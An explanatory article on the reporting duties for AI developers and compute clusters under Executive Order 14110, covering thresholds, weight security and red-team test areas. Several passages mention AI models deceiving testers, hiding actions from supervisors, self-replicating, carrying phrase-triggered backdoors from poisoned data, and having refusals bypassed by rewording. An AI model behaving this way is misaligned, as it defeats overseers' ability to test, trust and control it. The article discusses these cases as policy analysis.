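# Reporting duties for dual-use foundation models under the 2023 US executive order on AI

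## Background: the order, the agencies and the promises that came first

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also imposed duties on private companies. It instructed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of certain safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster (a set of networked machines able to train a model together) had to report that too. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

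Under section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), developers had to give the government "information, reports, or records". The section did not require them to obtain a licence, reach a particular test score or get official approval before releasing a model. If a developer's tests revealed an alarming ability, it had to report the result, but section 4.2 did not stop it from then releasing the model.

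In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new federal agency that would register developers of generative AI and could issue licences, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, a news report from the day the order was signed. Biden's order did not create this agency.

Until official testing guidance existed, the order required a company to report the results of any red-team testing it "has conducted" in four listed areas, so a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The requirement after the guidance appeared is less clear, but even then section 4.2 attached no consequence to a bad result. Elsewhere in the order, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend whether the government should require safety evaluations of models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear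 weapons. Early readers sometimes took the order to be stricter than it was. Roll Call wrote of safety tests that "companies must undertake before AI systems are released", and the law firm Covington told clients that the order required red-teaming as well as reporting.

### Models, compute, weights and red-teaming

A foundation model is an AI system, such as the models behind chatbots, that learns from a very large and varied body of data and has many different uses. The order defined a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be broadly trained and general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human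 control through deception. A model still counted if it had safeguards for end users.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a huge collection of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the data better. The Department of Commerce, in its statement on the day of the signing, called the weights "the arrays of numbers that form the linchpin of AI models". They matter for security because anyone who copies the files that hold them can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to remove its safeguards.

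Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order's main threshold for models was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The way operations are counted can matter for models near the threshold. BIS, the Commerce agency in charge of the reports, later specified in its draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. BIS also treated later fine-tuning as training, along with the initial run.

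Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system misbehave or show a dangerous ability. A red team working on biology might try to get a model to give a novice real help with a pathogen, and record how far the team got. The order's definition covered harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse.

### The two agencies

Two parts of the Commerce Department shared the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance. Much of it is optional for industry, including the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which the privacy group EPIC called voluntary in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming.

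The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to collect the reports. BIS also runs a licensing system for exports, in which exporters must wait for a decision before shipping. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, officials review applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial as they did before.

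BIS also surveys industries that matter to national defense, often at the request of the Defense Department, NASA or another agency. According to BIS's notice, these surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. The AI duties came out of this survey work. BIS treated AI developers as another industry to survey, using the information-gathering power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

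Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports, while NIST had 270 days to produce its testing guidance. Companies would therefore owe test results for about six months before the government had settled how they should test, so Biden wrote a provisional list of test areas into the order. On 26 July 2024, the 270th day, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that NIST had published final documents on managing generative-AI risks and on secure development. The government's AI Safety Institute was still seeking public comment on its guidelines about misuse of dual-use foundation models.

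### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Three months earlier, companies had made promises about most of what section 4.2 covered. On 21 July 2023 Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, White House, 2023). The seven companies made eight commitments, which the White House published in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

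On red-teaming, the companies promised internal and external testing for all major public releases of new models within scope. They would give significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lowering the barriers to making a weapon;
- the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems;
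- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

The promise on information sharing was looser and did not commit any company to send a particular document to a particular office. The companies would work toward sharing with one another and with governments what they learned about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To do so, they would set up or join a forum that could develop common standards.

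Each company promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. It would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

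Under the scope clause, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If a company well behind the leaders signed, those commitments might not cover its next model. The White House changed this for a second group of eight companies, which signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compares models with the signing company's own most advanced model. It also loosened the red-teaming promise slightly, since companies now had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities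 and use case".

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-team results would inform their decisions. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The administration had itself introduced the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

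### From promises to duties

On the day Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce said BIS would use the Defense Production Act to require developers to report how they were testing their models and protecting them from theft. The department said these measures "build on the White House voluntary commitments on safety, security, and trust".

The order's provisional list of test areas closely resembles the July list. It names biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. It leaves out bias, as well as chemical and radiological weapons, although those weapons remained in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The earlier promise to secure model weights became a duty to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them.

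The order's reporting duties differed from the July commitments, so Roll Call went too far in reporting that the order "codifies" them. Section 4.2 did not require developers to label AI-generated content, pay outsiders for finding flaws or publish anything. The July signers had promised public reports, whereas BIS would treat what it received as confidential. In other respects the order required more. No signer had promised in July to tell the government about a training run still being planned, or where its computing clusters were. A company that had made no commitments in July would also owe the same reports as one that had.

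Developers were also writing their own policies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published with the July commitments, included a pledge to "pilot and refine concrete governance practices" for highly capable models. Several companies went on to publish what are now usually called safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and are often built around capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards are required. They were an attempt to fill the gap GovAI had noticed, which Biden's order left open.

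### The separate plan for cloud providers

Subsections (c) and (d) of section 4.2 deal instead with American cloud companies that rent out computing power, and with their foreign customers. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring a provider to report whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and send the same reports through the American provider.

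An executive order of January 2021 told Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. BIS explained in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers are hard to trace because they rent American servers, do their damage and quickly move to replacements. Commerce's work on the checks was unfinished when Biden's 2023 order extended it to cover AI training.

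The cloud provisions also had a different legal basis from the developer duties. Section 4.2(e) gives Commerce the powers of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats once a president has declared a national emergency. Biden notified the Speaker of the House under that law the day he issued the order, in a letter printed as *House Document 118-75* (2023). Covington's summary, however, grouped the cloud provisions with the developer duties as resting on the Defense Production Act.

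BIS published its cloud proposal on 29 January 2024. Under the text reproduced in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Unlike the developer duties, the proposal would also have let Commerce, after an investigation, prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in particular countries. The proposal had not become final when the order was revoked, and a copy collected in March 2025 still lists it as proposed.

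### Timeline, July 2023 to January 2025

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the voluntary commitments.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies sign.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The 90-day deadline is two days away.
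- **29 January 2024:** BIS publishes the cloud proposal. The White House announces, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that agencies have used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers.
- **29 April 2024:** Public comment on the cloud proposal closes.
- **26 July 2024:** The White House reports that agencies have finished the order's 270-day tasks, and that Apple has joined the voluntary commitments.
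- **11 September 2024:** BIS proposes a rule that would turn the one-off survey into quarterly reporting, with comments due by 11 October.
- **30 October 2024:** The White House lists the developers' reporting duties among its achievements of the year in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order. BIS has not issued a final version of the quarterly rule.

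## Which models and computing clusters were covered

Executive Order 14110 described the models it covered in two ways that did not quite match. Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model largely by its dangerous abilities. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and provided temporary ones based on training compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacements in September 2024 but never finalized them.

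### An ability test and a compute test

No one can observe a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists. Even with a finished model, two testers could disagree about whether it "substantially" lowers the barrier to making a weapon, or about how easily someone could modify it to do so. The order gave no test or score for settling such disagreements.

The temporary conditions in the White House text needed only counting. They covered:

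- any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations;
- any model whose developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, using more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *The AI Executive Order*, a note to clients, that the compute conditions applied to "any model" above the threshold, but companies had to report information only about dual-use foundation models. The firm thought this was probably because every model above the threshold necessarily met the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

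A very large language model that passed the computing threshold would plausibly also meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but a biology model could pass its threshold of 10^23 operations without meeting the definition. Such a model might have only 5 billion parameters, while the definition required at least tens of billions. A model trained mainly on DNA would also be hard to describe as trained on "broad data" or useful across a wide range of contexts.

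Others read the two tests differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, treats the threshold of 10^26 operations as a second way to qualify, besides meeting the definition. BIS took a narrower view in its Federal Register notice, saying it meant the rule to apply to dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions. The draft regulation was broader than the notice. It required a company to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, and mentioned dual-use foundation models only in the list of follow-up questions.

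Under all of these readings except the Future of Life Institute's, the duties did not cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold. A harmless model above the threshold was easier to settle, because Section 4.2 applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. A company therefore could not wait to find out whether its model was dangerous before reporting.

### How much training 10^26 operations is

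For a standard language model, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses it as a cross-check on its own figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments, or other small units, that a model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

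Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the order's threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold with a model of the same size. The model is well above the threshold of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act.

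Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only those parameters, whereas the order's definition referred to all the parameters a model "contains". A developer can therefore build a model that is very large under the definition but takes fairly little compute to train.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold by Morrison Foerster's calculation. The firm also cited a Time report that a Biden administration official had said the threshold was set to exclude current models but would probably cover the next generation. The GPT-3 figure is much more consistent with that account than with a White House spokesperson's statement to MIT Technology Review, also quoted by the firm, that the mandate would apply to all future commercial AI models in the US.

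### How large a cluster had to be

A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the same run takes about 29 days.

| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10^26 operations at full speed | 10^26 operations at 40% | 10^23 operations at 40% |
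|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 per second | 11.6 days | 28.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^19 per second | 116 days | 289 days | 6.9 hours |

In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute calculated that a cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, could train a reportable biological model in 1,000 seconds. It suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, since a cluster of roughly that speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in one quarter. At 40% utilisation, completing that run in 90 days would require a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second.

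A company with a cluster capable of 5 × 10^19 operations per second could finish training a reportable model in about 58 days without having to report the cluster. It would still have to file reports on the model, but if it didn't, BIS would have no record of the cluster to raise suspicion.

The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on how one reads their specifications. Morrison Foerster estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, using Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for each. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. Ordinary training does not benefit from sparsity, and without it the H100 is about half as fast, so the cluster would need roughly 100,000 chips. For Nvidia's newer B200, *Thomson* uses a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which gives about 44,000 chips. These chips also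 work faster on shorter numbers, and neither the order nor the proposed rule specified the precision of the numbers being multiplied, so a company could have defended more than one chip count.

The cluster threshold was very high in 2023. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's entire computing capacity that year was equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips, about enough for one cluster that met the threshold if OpenAI had put it all in one place. The estimate for 2025 is 1.7 million H100s.

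According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That is about 15 times the order's threshold for clusters. A training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in about two days.

### What the proposed rule would have changed

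BIS kept the main number for models and altered most of what surrounded it.

| | Order's temporary conditions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, not counting sparsity |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
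| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counts as training |
| Multiply-accumulate (A × B + C) | Not mentioned | Counts as two operations |

The proposed rule would have exempted slower clusters by raising the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s. Because it excluded sparsity, a cluster would have needed the higher of the two H100 counts to reach the threshold. Dropping the single-site condition, however, would have brought more clusters in. Morrison Foerster had predicted that some companies would build just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had once designed chips to fall just under an export limit. A company could have stayed below the order's threshold by splitting its machines between two neighbouring data centres, but the proposed rule would still have counted them together if a fast enough network joined them.

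Counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations matches the formula above. A developer that counted it as one would have halved its total, and could have presented a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 9.5 × 10^25.

BIS did not say whether a company should add the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Fine-tuning alone can use very little. *Thomson* reports 1.2 × 10^20 operations for adjusting the values of one small model, about a millionth of the threshold. If both runs count, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has a reportable model of its own. But if each run is counted separately, a developer could split one very large training effort into several runs below the threshold.

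BIS's proposed reporting rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It defined "company" to include universities, research centres and other non-profit bodies.

### How many companies and models were over the line

In the same notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said all of them were well-resourced technology companies. It added that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". BIS had surveyed developers eight months earlier, yet its estimate still allowed for the possibility that no company exceeded either threshold.

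For the remark about models, BIS cited *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI report from April 2024. The report found 81 models above 10^23 operations, with only a few at 10^25 or more. It also projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 before the end of 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. This projection suggested that "virtually all" would not remain accurate for long.

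The forecast was only slightly early. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Trump had revoked the order a few weeks earlier, but the duties may still have applied to Grok-3 because they covered training in progress as well as finished models. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 133 days on a cluster at the reporting threshold at 40% utilisation. Unless xAI had a far bigger cluster, it probably did much of the training while the order was in force.

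Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries, and only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true figure may be below 10^26. Several other likely candidates, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. A later Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

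These counts cover only what outsiders can establish, and the real number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a conservative case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80. The largest runs have probably grown too. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model of 2026.

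Epoch's median projection is that 235 models will exceed the reporting threshold by 2030, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 by the end of 2028. The number of companies would grow more slowly, since one company can train many models. For example, xAI developed two of the three models that Epoch has placed above the threshold.

### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

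The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told BIS that computing power is "a poor measure of AI model risk". It argued that a model could use a great deal of compute and pose little threat, while a better-designed one could be more dangerous and fall below the reporting threshold. It wanted thresholds based on performance and updated as the technology changed. It pointed to draft guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute, which started from a model's capabilities.

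Good evidence supports the Center's complaint. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), from a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, by the time Trump revoked the order, a developer could have matched an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2.8 × 10^25, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

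MIRI also noted that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model in one area for little extra compute, and that developers can get more out of a finished model with better prompts and outside tools. Developers' choices in 2025 further weakened the link between size and ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's, although the earlier trend would have implied 10^27 operations. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reported that it did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals.

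Compute used when people run a model may be a bigger problem. A model can often do better on a hard task if it works for longer or makes many attempts, and neither adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

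*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that inference scaling "threatens to break" regulation by training compute. It also said that many techniques for using extra inference compute reached a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. It proposed adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that developers had further trained to make good use of extra inference compute.

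MIRI nevertheless supported the compute threshold, calling it the best measure available, and Encode, an AI policy group, took much the same view in its own comment. The main reason to agree with them is that a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, using the number of chips, their speed and roughly how long it will need them. It can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, which also limits the capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks.

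Section 4.2 required companies to report planned training and the security around it. If reporting began only once a model had performed well on a dangerous task, the government would hear about the training run after the model's weights already existed and could be stolen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that, until recently, governments learned of new leading models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice.

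The timing argument does not apply to red-team results, because a model has to exist before it can be red-teamed. BIS could have asked for results from any model that showed a listed ability, regardless of the compute used to train it. The Center proposed replacing compute thresholds with performance thresholds, but using both would have worked better.

Developers can also measure compute more easily than anyone else can. When companies do not publish the details, Epoch AI often has to infer training compute from test scores, and its check of this method found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing thresholds rely on companies' self-reported figures. The cluster reports would have given BIS a partial check on those figures, since it could have questioned a company that reported a huge cluster but no large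 training run.

The case for the proposed rule is weakest for biological models. Encode warned that models trained narrowly on biological data, with computing power well below the proposed thresholds, could be at least as dangerous as general models above them. The order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models was at least an attempt to address this risk. Under the proposed rule, these models would be left to a separate survey, and their developers would not have to file quarterly reports.

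People who accepted a compute threshold disagreed about which way to move it. MIRI expected that better algorithms might require a lower one. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to raise it or cope with a fast-growing number of models, and BIS expected future updates to limit how many companies had to report. Lowering the threshold might have been less burdensome than these concerns suggest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, against 81 above 10^26, so a threshold ten times lower would cover only about twice as many models. That seems a reasonable burden, because developers would only have to report and would not have to wait for a licence.

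## What had to be reported: training plans, weight security and red-team results

Executive Order 14110 covers training plans, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters in a sentence or two each, and does not specify a form, a list of questions or a minimum level of detail. Commerce had to work those out, first for its January 2024 survey and then for the rule BIS proposed that September.

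Companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, had to report the information "on an ongoing basis". A company could therefore be required to report before it had trained anything.

### Training plans

Clause (A) of section 4.2(a)(i) covered current and planned training and other development work on dual-use foundation models. It did not specify how far ahead a company had to look or how firm a plan had to be. A company that had reserved chips and set a start date clearly had a planned activity, but one whose researchers had only sketched a successor model for the following year could have argued that it did not. BIS later proposed that companies report activities planned for the next six months.

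Clause (A) does not mention the expected start date, the amount of training compute or the location of the machines, all of which a useful filing would include. The order required developers to report who owned the model's weights, not who owned its training data, and it required details of computing power only in the reports on clusters. Wired's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) incorrectly said that the order called for details of the computing power used and of who owned the data fed to the model.

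Companies also had to describe how they protected "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats", meaning how they prevented tampering. An intruder might, for example, slip altered examples into the training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests could easily miss this because the testers would not know the phrase. If a company explained who could change its data and code, and how it checked for changes, officials would learn about a risk that red-team results might not show.

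In its Federal Register notice, BIS gave mostly industrial reasons for wanting this information. The government needed to know how many US companies were developing these models, and what kinds of models they were, to decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types. It wanted the security details because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model that the defense industry relied on.

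Developers did not have to report what they expected a new model to be able to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the federal government could detect AI-related threats, suggested that the reports could later include predictions of dangerous capabilities. Developers can make such predictions, though only roughly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of guidance from a body within NIST, advises them to forecast a model's abilities by studying similar models already in use, and to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. Even a rough forecast would have helped officials decide which training runs to ask about first.

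### Who held the weights and how they guarded them

Clause (B) covered the "ownership and possession" of model weights and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them. A developer can own the weights while a cloud provider stores them, and a business partner may hold another copy under licence. A list of every holder could show officials how many organisations a thief might target.

The order did not say what a description of security should include. Judging by the Institute's draft, a good one might cover limits on which employees can reach the weights, controls that require two people to approve access, and protection against someone copying out very large files. The draft also suggests hiring specialists to try to break in and keeping a summary of what they find.

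Clause (B) did not require companies to report the results of such break-in tests, although these would be much better evidence of whether the protection worked than a list of measures. It also set no security standard, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection.

The clause also did not mention theft. A company that discovered a theft would arguably have had to report it, because the duty was ongoing and someone else now possessed the weights. But the order set no deadline for such a report, and a company that had not noticed the theft would have filed the same information as before.

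The clause was a poor fit for openly released models. Once a developer has put weights online for anyone to download, it cannot list everyone who possesses them, and protecting its own copy no longer keeps them secret. For these models, information about security before release would have been the most useful.

### Clusters

Companies, individuals and any other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

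Cluster owners did not have to report what the cluster was for, who rented it or how they guarded it. BIS noted that a cluster owner that also developed dual-use foundation models had to file the developers' reports too. A cloud company that only rented out machines did not have to file those reports, even if it stored a customer's model weights. In that case, the customer had to describe how the weights were protected, and might have to rely on what the cloud company told it.

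The words "on an ongoing basis" appear only in the part of the section that covers developers. This left some doubt about whether an owner that doubled the size of a reported cluster had to report it again. BIS's proposal for quarterly updates would have removed most of that doubt.

Officials could not have told from a cluster report which model a company was training on the cluster. The Future of Life Institute asked BIS to make developers state what hardware they used for each covered training run. It also wanted chipmakers to report large purchases and data centres to report the type and number of their chips. BIS could then have looked for large purchases that did not appear in any cluster report. This would have been a far bigger system than the order's, which relied on owners to report their own clusters.

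### The four test areas

Clause (C) dealt with red-team results and had two versions, one for the period before NIST issued guidance on red-teaming and one for afterwards. In the first period, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, which a company might test by checking whether novices get further with the model than without it;
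- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, as a model might if it could operate a web browser or laboratory equipment;
- self-replication or propagation, such as a model copying its own weights to another machine and starting to run there.

The tools category was by far the broadest, since it could have covered almost any test in which a model took actions instead of only producing text. The biological category concerned only non-state actors, so it excluded tests of whether a model could speed up a government's weapons programme.

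The four test areas omit deception that lets a model evade human control, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes it as an example. If a company's red team found that a model hid its actions from its supervisors, the company had no clear duty to report the result unless the test also involved tools or self-replication. This was a serious gap because a model that deceives its testers could appear harmless in the four areas, so officials needed to know about deception to judge the other results.

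It was also uncertain which tests counted as red-teaming. The order defined it as testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", so a written exam on a model's knowledge of viruses might not qualify. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, describes the duty as covering "certain evaluation results", which would include such an exam. The Institute's draft repeats the order's definition, but its practical advice separates measuring a model's abilities from red-teaming its safeguards. A company that made the same distinction could have reported its attempts to get past the safeguards and withheld its measurements of what the model could do without them. The four areas are evidence against that reading, since one of them, self-replication, is an ability and not a weakness in a safeguard.

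Companies also had to report the measures they had taken in response to red-team results. A developer might have trained the model to refuse certain requests, removed dangerous material from its training data or added a filter that blocks harmful answers. Officials could learn from this whether a company had responded to a worrying result, but not necessarily whether the response had worked, because the order did not require companies to test the model again. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request.

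*AI Emergency Preparedness* considered the red-team results the most useful part of the reports for detecting threats, because they could alert the government to an unexpected safety problem. Besides the missing predictions, it listed two other gaps: developers did not have to describe their procedures for keeping national security risks at an acceptable level, or show that they could shut down or delete a model in an emergency.

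### Whether anyone had to test

Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report results only from testing that it "has conducted". Bloomberg Law's *Biden Signs Sweeping Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was therefore wrong, for that period, to report that the order "requires developers to safety-test new models".

The wording for the later period gives Bloomberg Law's reading more support. Companies would then have to report the results of "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in relevant red-team testing based on the guidance. The order omits "has conducted" here but uses it in the next sentence, so the omission may be deliberate. It would also be hard for a company to report these results without running the tests.

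The case against a duty to test is stronger. Section 4.2(a) told Commerce to make companies "provide" information, and the clauses under it list the subjects that information should cover. Biden told NIST to write guidance "to enable" developers to carry out red-teaming, and NIST called the resulting guidelines voluntary. Biden also asked separately for advice on whether to require safety evaluations, which would have made less sense if section 4.2 had already required them.

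This created a bad incentive, because the more tests a developer ran, the more results it had to hand over, some of them perhaps alarming, and a developer that ran none had nothing to disclose. The incentive was probably weak for the best-known companies, since fifteen had already promised the White House that they would test. If a company training one of the world's largest models reported that it had never checked whether the model could help with biological weapons, officials would at least have known to contact that company.

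The duty to report test results covered tests that "the company has conducted", so it did not cover an independent researcher's discovery of a dangerous ability after release. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that researchers were free to tell the government themselves but had little guidance on how to do so.

### Whether results had to arrive before release

Officials described the duty as a check before release. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing people to use them. He also promised that companies would share "rigorous independent test results". A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stated that companies must share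 the results of "all red-team safety tests" and that these measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public".

Some outside readers repeated this. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023) said that certain developers would have to submit all their results for government review before releasing a new model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the duty "premarket reporting". Three months later, in an interview published by the insurance magazine Carrier Management, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, still said that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release.

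Clause (C) of section 4.2(a) required companies to report red-team results for any "developed" model but did not mention release, so a company could have put a finished model on sale before reporting the results. The company's own staff could have done the testing. Until NIST issued its guidance, the duty covered only tests in four areas.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's description was closer to the order's text. At Stanford in January 2024, she said companies would have to tell her department whenever they trained a new large language model and share "the safety data—so we can review it". Wired noted that she did not say what the government might do with the information.

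The order left the timing of reports open, so Commerce might have been able to close the gap by tying the deadline to a model's release. BIS chose calendar quarters instead. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that important developments could occur within days, between reports, and asked BIS to require notice of unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery. That would have been a real improvement, but the reports would still not have served as a check before release.

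### NIST's guidance stayed a draft

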